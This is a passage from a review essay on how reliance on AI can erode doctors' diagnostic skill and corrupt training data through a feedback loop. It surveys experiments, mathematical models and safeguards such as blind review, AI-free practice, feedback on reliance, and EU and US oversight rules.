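This suggests how skill loss could damage data. Less skilled doctors would probably give less consistent diagnoses, and a slight shared tendency to choose the harmless diagnosis could become a strong one in the next model. Glickman and Sharot did not test this with medical records, and they studied only one turn of the cycle because they did not train a second classifier on the last group's answers.

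People also learned from an accurate algorithm, which reduced the average error in their own estimates of the direction of moving dots from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm pushed their estimates about two points in the direction of its bias. The two effects were equally strong by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Working with AI can therefore improve people's skills or teach them errors, and they may not realise when they are learning errors.

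Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the bias lasts. In three experiments with a simulated diagnostic task, Vicente and Matute (2023, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*) found that people kept making a biased AI's errors after its advice stopped. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people could do this task well without help, so they had little need to rely on the AI.

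In 2025, Vicente and colleagues tested 86 medical students, some of whom trained with a simulated AI that was usually right but consistently wrong on one type of difficult case. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the students who had trained with the AI later worked alone, they got 26% of such cases wrong, compared with 1% for those who had trained without it. On new, ambiguous cases, they chose the category the AI had favoured 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other group. On the remaining cases, they made almost no errors, while the other group got about 2% wrong.

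Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the original significance tests treated answers as independent, although each student gave many answers. The task was also much simpler than diagnosing a patient, since it depended on the proportion of dark and light cells in an image. Even so, a difference of 25 percentage points is hard to dismiss and is the clearest evidence of mis-skilling discussed here.

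Hiding a model's output from the people who check it does not make their labels independent if they have already learned its mistakes. These students had not seen the AI's answers to the test cases, but if a hospital had asked them to check the AI on the cases it always got wrong, they would have marked about a quarter of its errors as correct.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of learning happens in real clinics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had worked out the model's criteria without being told them.

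### When reliance follows performance

People could also lose skill without learning any mistakes. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who repeatedly does similar tasks, delegates some of them to an AI and receives accurate feedback on all the results. Her skill, *θ*, runs from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of tasks she delegates. The AI's skill, *A*, is fixed. The two quantities change over time at these rates:

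- Skill: *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]
- Delegation: *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

In the first equation, she learns by doing tasks herself and forgets by delegating them, and Δ sets how strongly she forgets. In the second, she delegates more when the AI's work is better than hers and less when it is worse, and *κ* sets how quickly she adjusts.

If she always delegated the same share, her skill would settle at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), wherever it started. But because she adjusts that share, there are two stable outcomes, one where she is fully skilled and delegates nothing and one where she has no skill and delegates everything.

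Her starting point determines which outcome she reaches. In the paper's default example, *A* is 0.5 and Δ is 2. Suppose she starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% of her tasks. In the bracketed part of the skill equation, learning adds 0.35 and forgetting subtracts 0.30, so her skill rises. She is now better than the AI, so she delegates less and improves further. If she instead starts by delegating 40%, learning adds 0.30 and forgetting subtracts 0.40. Her skill falls below the AI's, and she delegates more and more.

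A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely. If *A* is 0.8, the person who delegates 30% also ends up with no skill, even though her results are better at first. In the model, anyone who starts with less skill than the AI eventually does worse using it than she would have alone.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that anyone who practises alone will eventually become perfect and overtake any imperfect AI. Optimists would reject this assumption. If a doctor could never become as good as the model, she would lose skill by delegating to it, but her patients could still get better diagnoses.

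The model also shows why bad data might interrupt skill loss. Lowering *A* makes the skilled outcome easier to reach, so a deteriorating AI would push some people back to doing their own work. This would not help someone who delegated most of her tasks and whose skill had already fallen to 0.2, because an AI that had declined from 0.8 to 0.5 would still outperform her. It also would not help if people overestimated the AI. Huang and Vishnoi show that overestimation makes the low-skill outcome more likely, and a trust loop would cause overestimation by making an AI look more accurate than it is.

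Huang and Vishnoi do not claim to have calibrated their equations to real people. They also tried versions in which the AI's performance varied, people had several skills, or people learned from the AI's answers. These versions still had two stable outcomes, but people who learned from the AI kept some skill in the worse one.

### A threshold fitted to four fields

Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a similar pair of equations in *The enrichment paradox*, but add social pressure to delegate and assume that people with very little skill relearn slowly. They claim that human capability collapses once AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85, where 1 is expert level. In their simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90.

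They estimated how quickly people forget from one result in each of four fields:

| Field | Decline they fitted | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% over four sessions | The comparison was with classmates who had practised without AI, not with the students' own earlier ability |
| Colonoscopy | 21% over 12 weeks | The study could not rule out other causes |
| Navigation | 30% over three years | They inferred the decline from a correlation of −0.68 |
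| Aviation | 38% over about 20 years | This was the share of pilots who failed a task, not a fall in their ability |

The units of the aviation figure matter because a small drop in scores can cause a large rise in failures. If the pass mark is 70 and every pilot's score falls from 72 to 69, all of them fail, although their scores have dropped by only about 4%. The mathematics result is uncertain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed it with methods suited to a small number of classrooms and estimated a fall of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 12.4 to a rise of 1.5.

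The equations were bound to fit, because each field had only one result and one adjustable forgetting rate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom", but argue that they are still informative because the same equations can describe such different fields. That is weak support, because many other equations could also fit one result per field.

Park and colleagues ran a larger test on 102 national mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Their skill equation explained about 95% of the variation. But different teenagers took the exams each time, so a fall in scores does not show that individuals lost skills. The predicted collapse also depends on the equation for how people decide to delegate, which the test did not check because internet adoption was an input.

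The paper's claim that skill loss is almost irreversible is also doubtful, because its own skill equation implies that people recover, though slowly, if the AI disappears completely. A person with no skill would then reach 0.9 in only about three times as long as she would need starting from 0.5.

GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023 on Park and colleagues' measure, which compares benchmark scores with those of experts. That is above their threshold of 0.85, but it does not refute the threshold, because a collapse could take years to appear. Huang and Vishnoi's equations, however, have no universal threshold, because the danger also depends on a person's skill and how much she already delegates. A hospital therefore has little reason to treat 0.85 as a safety limit.

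### Who benefits from keeping people skilled

An employer could interrupt the decline by giving staff more unassisted work, but may lose money by doing so. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers perform worse than its AI. Every task the firm gives a worker reduces output now but maintains a skill the firm will need if the AI fails.

Suppose an AI completes 95 of every 100 tasks correctly and a worker completes 80, but without practice she would complete only 50. If the firm gives her a fifth of the work, it loses three correct results per 100 tasks. Keeping her in practice gains 30 correct results per 100, but only while the AI is unavailable. If that is 2% of the time, the average gain is 0.6 per 100, much less than the three lost. The gain matches the loss only if the AI is unavailable 10% of the time.

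The worker can also take her skill elsewhere. Singh and colleagues draw on the economist Gary Becker's argument that firms have little reason to pay for general training, because other employers will offer a trained worker a wage that reflects her new skill. Their model gives the same result when workers care little about how much a job will teach them. But if workers care a lot, firms may compete for them by offering more practice, especially when fixed salary bands keep firms from competing on pay.

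This competition could leave newcomers without the practice they need, even at firms that invest in skill. When workers cannot move, the firm in the model gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. When workers can move, the firm may instead favour the most skilled of those who still perform worse than the AI.

The model is theoretical and uses no data from real firms. It also counts only failures that cause the worker to take over, leaving out errors that nobody notices. Skilled doctors also catch such errors and provide independent labels, but much of that benefit may go to model developers and other hospitals. If so, a hospital that considers only its own costs would maintain less skill than patients as a whole need.

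Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion about shared knowledge. They distinguish general knowledge from knowledge about a person's own situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example of an investor who needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk she can tolerate. People usually learn both together, and what they learn adds to general knowledge.

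If an AI gives people good enough advice about their own situations, they make less effort to learn and contribute less to general knowledge. In a model of this effect, general knowledge can eventually disappear if the advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort enough in response. This can happen without anyone forgetting what they know or the AI's advice getting worse. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this collapse less likely.

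This working paper had not been peer reviewed when it was issued. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in its model consists of identical people and that generations do not overlap. In medicine, senior doctors work alongside juniors and can pass on what they know. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as partial evidence for the theory. But programmers may just have stopped posting questions that others had already answered, so the decline does not necessarily mean that knowledge was lost.

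*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model of an AI that pools people's knowledge. In the model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a wide range of conditions. Slower updating makes such a weighting possible, and systems trained on local or specialised data perform better than a single global one.

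### How either side could be right

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that doctors accept a share *r* of a model's outputs unchecked, and that their skill *s* is the probability that they catch an error when they do check. In each period, practice adds 0.1(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) to *s* and disuse subtracts 0.1*rs*. The net change is 0.1(1 − *r* − *s*), so skill settles at *s* = 1 − *r*.

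If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the share of records that are wrong is *e*[1 − (1 − *r*)*s*]. Once skill has settled, the results are:

| Model error | Accepted unchecked | Errors caught when checking | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 3.75% |
| 4% | 90% | 10% | 3.96% |
| 3% | 90% | 10% | 2.97% |

A new model that is wrong in 4% of cases leaves more errors in the record than the old one, because doctors now check so little. At 3% it leaves fewer, even though doctors have lost just as much skill. The two models leave equally many errors when the new one is wrong in about 3.8% of cases, so it has to make about a quarter fewer errors than the old one to avoid making the record worse.

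Most of the harm in this example comes from doctors checking less often rather than from their becoming worse at catching errors. If they accepted 90% of outputs without checking but still caught half the errors in the rest, the model with a 4% error rate would leave 3.80% of records wrong, and skill loss would add only 0.16 percentage points.

But skill loss can more than undo an early improvement. If the new model is wrong in 3.9% of cases, the share of wrong records first falls from 3.75% to 3.71%, then rises as skill fades, passing its old level in the fourth period and settling at 3.86%. A hospital that evaluated the model only in the first three periods would conclude that it had helped.

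The example so far assumes that wrong records don't affect the next model. Suppose instead that each new model's error rate is 3.125%, from causes unrelated to the records, plus half the percentage of records that are wrong. When doctors accept half the outputs unchecked, the error rate stays at the original 5%. If they accept 90% unchecked, it rises to 5.6% in the next model and 5.9% in the one after, then levels off at about 6.2%, with 6.1% of records wrong.

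The two declines now reinforce each other, but not without limit, because each model passes on only about half of its errors. To bring wrong records back to 3.75%, developers would have to reduce the model's other errors by about 39%, up from a quarter before. Whether optimists or pessimists are right depends on whether developers improve their models faster than this.

### What could stop the cycle

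None of the parts of this cycle has been measured well enough to say which side is right. The models rely on several untested assumptions:

- Huang and Vishnoi assume that people judge the AI's work and their own accurately.
- Park and colleagues assume that people with almost no skill relearn very slowly, whereas Greengrass expects a forgotten skill to return faster than a new one develops.
- Singh and colleagues assume that firms and workers know how the AI will improve.
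- Acemoglu and colleagues assume that individual learning adds to general knowledge, and their collapse requires people to cut back sharply on learning when AI advice improves.
- The illustration assumes that doctors keep accepting 90% of outputs even as the model gets worse, and that half the share of wrong records carries over into the next model's error rate.

The first three models also leave out the path from human errors to training data, so they describe only how people change.

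Outside feedback would help people notice when an AI model gets worse, but it might not preserve their skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person gets accurate feedback on every task but can still lose her skill, because she delegates more whenever the feedback shows that the AI is better than she is.

Feedback may not improve learning much either. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave medical students AI advice on simulated diagnoses, and told some of them after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from cases the students later diagnosed alone. On cases that depended on an undisclosed criterion, students who had received feedback got 56% right, compared with 48% for those who had received only advice. But the correct answer to all these cases was "positive", and the feedback group did worse on the other cases. The two groups' overall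 accuracy was about the same, so the feedback group may just have answered "positive" more often.

Visible AI failures warn people and also make them practise. In Park and colleagues' simulations, occasional AI failures raise human capability 2.7-fold. People have to notice the failures for this to happen, though, and *MDEF-AI* warns that as clinicians come to trust a system, they may become more reassured by the absence of an alert. If the record attributes a missed tumour only to the radiologist when the software missed it too, her hospital might conclude that she needs more help from the software, which would increase her reliance on it.

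Independent labels can keep the training data accurate even if doctors do not regain their skill. Suppose the developers in the illustration replace the hospital's records with accurate labels from biopsies or from specialists who have not learned the model's mistakes. The next model's error rate falls from 6.2% to 3.1%, although doctors still catch only one error in ten when they check. This stops the model from getting worse but leaves the hospital's doctors no better prepared to work without it.

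## What protects skill and independent evidence

Accurate labels would stop the model in that illustration from getting worse, but the hospital's doctors would still catch only one error in ten. Protecting their skill takes other measures. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a news article about AI and doctors' skills, lists several and reports that no clinical trial has shown that any of them prevents deskilling.

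The grades below are therefore lenient. "Tested" means researchers compared the measure with an alternative and recorded the result the measure is meant to improve, even if the experiment used members of the public and took less than an hour. "Partly tested" means the evidence covers a related result or a different use.

| Measure | Protects | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Skill | Only proposed | Patients go without the tool |
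| Simulation | Skill | Only proposed | Staff time |
| First opinion before the model's | Skill and data | Partly tested | Minutes per case |
| Hints in place of answers | Skill | Tested | Frustrated users |
| Feedback on one's own reliance | Skill | Tested | Logging of staff |
| Marking AI-drafted text | Data | Only proposed | Marks that survive editing |
| Cases labelled without sight of the model | Data | Partly tested | Specialists' time |
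| Keeping older human records | Data | Partly tested | Outdated medicine |
| Checking against later outcomes | Data | Partly tested | Delay and follow-up |
| Unassisted tests | Monitoring | Partly tested | Many cases |
| Override rates | Monitoring | Only proposed | False reassurance |

### Practice without the model

A hospital could switch the model off for one shift in ten. This might well help doctors keep their skills, since pilots' recent practice predicted the accuracy of their manual landings better than their total experience did. But nobody has compared doctors who have regular AI-free shifts with doctors who don't, so a hospital cannot know how many shifts would be enough. The Polish endoscopists still did nearly half their colonoscopies without CADe. If CADe did cause their detection rate to fall, that much unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

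AI-free shifts also deprive patients of the tool's benefit if it works. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, a programme that screened 100,000 women a year and read a tenth of the mammograms without AI would find about 14 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, and others would be found later. Even so, a woman whose cancer was missed could reasonably object that the hospital had used her mammogram for staff practice. Her objection would be weaker if the tool had no proven benefit.

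Simulation avoids this problem because no patient depends on the answer. Teachers can also choose diseases that a trainee might see only two or three times, and remove the model without warning. But doctors know that the patient is not real, and they may work harder or less hard than they would on a ward.

One compromise is for the doctor to record her own diagnosis before she sees the model's. She practises on real cases, and the patient still benefits from the tool. VietNamNet points out that this rule becomes harder to enforce as AI becomes easier to access. A resident whose hospital hides the model's answer may still be able to consult another one on her phone.

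WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes a doctor using a model to check a view he had already formed. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, who led the review on supervising clinical AI use, had a patient on a ventilator whose test indicated streptococcal pneumonia. He remembered that the patient had tested positive months earlier and suspected that the test was picking up the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, a program that searches medical literature, whether this was possible. After reading its references, he kept the patient on broad-spectrum antibiotics, and later tests supported the decision. He had raised the doubt himself, so the program saved him a search without doing the diagnosis for him.

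In short experiments, asking people to answer first has reduced over-reliance on AI on average. De Jong reports that the benefit is greatest among people who enjoy hard thinking. In one of his own experiments, participants engaged with the extra step when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise followed the AI. Answering first may therefore help trainees least when the task is too hard for them.

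Recording an opinion first also takes time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and takes two minutes to record each opinion would spend 40 minutes a day on it. De Jong expects employers to favour faster tools, and he warns that people may learn to dismiss a repeated prompt, as they do with repeated warnings. They might also stop reflecting unless software prompts them, which would be a new form of dependence. The loss of accuracy looks small, since clinicians in Everett's trial who answered first scored only three points lower than those who saw the model's analysis first.

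### Hints and feedback

Another approach is to have the model give hints instead of answers. In the Turkish school trial described earlier, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints did less harm to students' later unaided scores than one that gave answers. However, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that some users get around the restriction.

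Maier and colleagues instead left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. Most participants could also use a language model that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only on request.

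The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. The first had no AI, and the second had only the assistant. The third had the assistant and received feedback from a language model after every problem. The feedback described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice next time. The fourth group had the assistant and earned points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The fifth group had the assistant, the feedback and the points.

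| Group | People | Problems on which they requested the answer | Correct during practice | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | n/a | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Among people with the assistant, feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of solving a test problem alone by about half (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Maier and colleagues count both results as significant because they had planned one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, both would fall just short of significance at the 5% level.

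No group did clearly better than the one that never had AI. The feedback group scored two percentage points higher than that group, but the averages and spreads in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval from about five points worse to nine points better. Maier and colleagues describe the two groups as close. The experiment provides some evidence that feedback helps people who use an assistant, but no good evidence that using an assistant with feedback teaches more than ordinary practice.

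Feedback also had little damage to prevent. People with the assistant alone scored only three points below those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of them ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of participants in one of Liu's experiments said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask was itself a protection. The experiment did not test this, because no group had an assistant that volunteered answers. If they are right, developers could easily build in the same requirement.

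Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of requesting full answers. After requesting one full answer, people without feedback requested the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Feedback did not make people noticeably better at predicting their own scores.

The points made people less likely to use the assistant at all, and the group that had only points got the lowest unaided score, although this too could be chance. A hospital that rewarded doctors for using AI less might likewise discourage useful questions without improving the doctors' skill. Giving feedback at work requires the employer to log what each person asks, which staff may regard as surveillance.

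The test came immediately after practice and covered arithmetic that adults have already learned at school. Nobody has tried this kind of feedback on doctors over months.

### What explanations can and cannot do

People might learn from a model's explanations even when it also gives them the answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 US adults choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and abilities. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with the AI's help, then five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI, setting it to be right about 71% of the time, and used GPT-4 to write its explanations.

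Some participants saw an ordinary explanation, which gave the reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw a contrastive one, which compared the AI's choice with the one a layperson would probably make. For instance, if a character wanted to lose weight and most people would pick pilates, the contrastive explanation might give reasons why running suited that goal better.

On the final unaided choices, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%, and those who had no AI got 32%. The eight-point difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant.

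The advantage over people who never had AI is less certain. Those people received no explanations, while Maier's comparison group saw worked solutions. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. This removed some weak performers from one side of the comparison, much as in Liu's first fractions experiment. The exclusions matter less for the comparison between the two explanations, because the rule applied to both groups.

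Contrastive explanations taught people more about exercise than the other kind did, but with either kind, people followed the AI's wrong advice 58% of the time. Another group chose first and then read an explanation of why the AI's choice was better. They followed wrong advice 59% of the time, so answering first did not protect them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a critique of a person's own answer is especially persuasive. This is a reason to be cautious about workflows like Everett's, which paired a first opinion with a model's critique.

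Explanations help people judge an answer only if they make a wrong answer easier to recognise. A language model can argue as fluently for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to the reader, from faithfulness, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A doctor who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation may approve of reasoning the model never used, and so become more trusting without learning anything about whether the answer is right.

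Users' preferences are a poor guide to faithfulness. Sun developed two versions of a method that explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain. One was more faithful, but people rated the other more helpful. A vendor who chose between them by surveying doctors could pick the less faithful one. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. When Sun and her colleagues trained models to score better on one measure, their scores on other measures often did not improve.

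An explanation can accurately describe a model's reasoning and still mislead a doctor if that reasoning is wrong. This also applies to the heat map in VietNamNet's example, which highlights the parts of a lung scan that most influenced the software. The map shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is cancer.

People can also rely on an AI's explanation instead of checking the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 members of the public to decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. The AI was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open two pieces of evidence for each claim. Of the people who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation.

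People with explanations found them more helpful, but they were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The groups accepted between 32% and 39% of the wrong verdicts, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading less evidence did not noticeably harm their decisions, and explanations did not raise their trust. Warren and colleagues think easy access to the evidence explains these results. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% did so.

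In a hospital, this favours software that shows the relevant test result or chart passage beside its conclusion, so that the doctor can check something other than the model's own prose. However, the finding comes from short claims with two documents each, and a patient's file may run to hundreds of pages.

### Keeping the record independent

Drafting software could mark every passage it writes, so that model developers could leave those passages out of training data or give them less weight. Without marks, developers have to guess which passages software wrote, and a screening program may throw out human writing too. Marks are easy to add but harder to keep accurate. If a doctor rewrites half a sentence and a colleague copies the paragraph into next week's note, the mark either disappears or covers words that a person wrote.

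Marks on AI-generated text also fail to show the model's influence when a doctor reads its diagnosis and types it herself. Recording whether she saw the model's output before deciding would be more useful, since her diagnosis could then count as an independent label only if she had not. Doctors who recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the model's would supply such labels as part of normal work, though the labels would be less reliable from a doctor who had picked up the model's mistakes.

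A hospital can avoid that problem by giving a random sample of cases to specialists who do not use the model. In the earlier example, where clinicians copied most of the model's answers, its measured sensitivity was 98%. Specialists whose errors were unrelated to the model's would bring that figure back to the true 80%. Checking a model's accuracy would take about 460 cases, or 77 hours of specialist time at ten minutes each, and the hospital would have to repeat this whenever the model or its patients changed. Researchers already use blind review to evaluate models, but nobody has tested it as a routine safeguard against a trust loop.

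Keeping human records from before language models is a cheaper safeguard. Laboratory experiments support this approach, because the original data continue to supply rare cases. The records also preserve old treatments and prejudices, which developers who train models on them must correct or accept. The records might work better as a fixed test than as training data. If a new model fails to recognise a rare disease in notes from 2015 that its predecessor could recognise, it has lost some diagnostic ability, even if it scores well on recent files.

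Later outcomes, such as a cancer that appears between screenings, do not depend on anyone's opinion of the draft. Researchers exposed the weakness of the Epic Sepsis Model by checking its alerts against what happened to patients. But a hospital may wait years for some outcomes, and it will miss the outcomes of patients who go elsewhere unless it can link their records.

Treatment can also prevent the outcome a model predicted, which makes a useful warning look like a false alarm. A hospital could address this by showing the model's predictions for randomly chosen patients and hiding them for the rest, but that would withhold a possibly helpful tool from some patients to learn whether it works. This is easiest to defend before the hospital adopts the tool, when its doctors do not know whether patients will benefit. If a good trial has already shown that the tool saves lives, withholding it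 to get cleaner data is much harder to justify.

Testing before adoption also lets the hospital measure how well its doctors work while none of them depend on the tool. If it starts measuring two years later, it will have no baseline.

### Noticing a decline

Unassisted tests measure skill directly, but a small test will miss a small decline. If a doctor gets 80 of 100 cases right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, a hospital would need roughly 1,090 cases before and 1,090 after. No single doctor can do that many, so the hospital would have to pool results across a department, which could hide a serious decline in one person. Colonoscopy is a partial exception, because a clinic can count detections on days when the software is off instead of setting an exam.

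Many hospitals could instead count how often doctors override the model, since the software can log this automatically, but that figure is almost useless by itself. Suppose that doctors at two hospitals each override 5% of the model's draft diagnoses and never overturn a correct one. At the first hospital, the model is right in 95% of cases and the doctors catch every error. At the second, it is right in 80% of cases and the doctors catch only a quarter of its errors, which leaves 15 in every 100 patients with a wrong diagnosis.

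A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since the model may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts. To find out which, the hospital needs someone to review a sample of accepted drafts without seeing the model's answer. None of the accepted drafts would be wrong at the first hospital, but about 16% would be at the second, so a sample of 50 there should contain around eight errors. Reviewers should also check overridden drafts, since a doctor who rejects a lot of good advice also has a high override rate.

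### Schools, hospitals and the law

Medical schools have responded mainly by teaching students about AI. Stanford made AI training compulsory for all its medical students in 2025, according to WBUR. The Association of American Medical Colleges' national framework, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, sets out the skills learners need to use AI safely at each stage of medical education.

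These courses may be worthwhile, but students can know that models make mistakes and still fail to spot one. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training and were still misled by planted errors. A school that wants its students to diagnose unaided also has to make them practise and take exams without the model.

Some educators want to change the rest of the curriculum too. At the AAMC's annual meeting in November 2026, two educators and an AI expert urged schools to move quickly and concentrate on physicians' distinctively human skills, according to the association's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026). If schools made room for this by cutting practice in diagnosis, they would be relying on the argument that unassisted diagnosis is becoming obsolete, before anyone has shown that physicians can safely lose that skill.

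Hospitals have also begun to act. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, vets every AI tool under a set framework before trainees can use it. Its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. In October, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) described hospitals introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. Vetting can keep bad tools away from trainees, but finding out what trainees learn from a good tool requires testing them without it.

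Regulators rely heavily on professionals to check AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they should stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. Neither article requires testing how well overseers perform without the system, so an employer could formally comply with staff who had lost the skill needed to disagree with it.

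*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this exemption. Even when professionals can review that basis, they may not do so, or may no longer know enough to do so. Warren's participants could all open the evidence, but many of those given an explanation left some of the evidence unread.

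Negligence law might give doctors a stronger reason to check a model's drafts. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the defendant did, a test that dates from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* in 1957. As long as careful doctors still check the drafts, a doctor who signs them unread risks being found negligent. But the test depends largely on what the profession does, so if most doctors stopped checking, a patient might find it harder to prove that her own doctor should have. Judges can still reject a common practice that has no logical basis.
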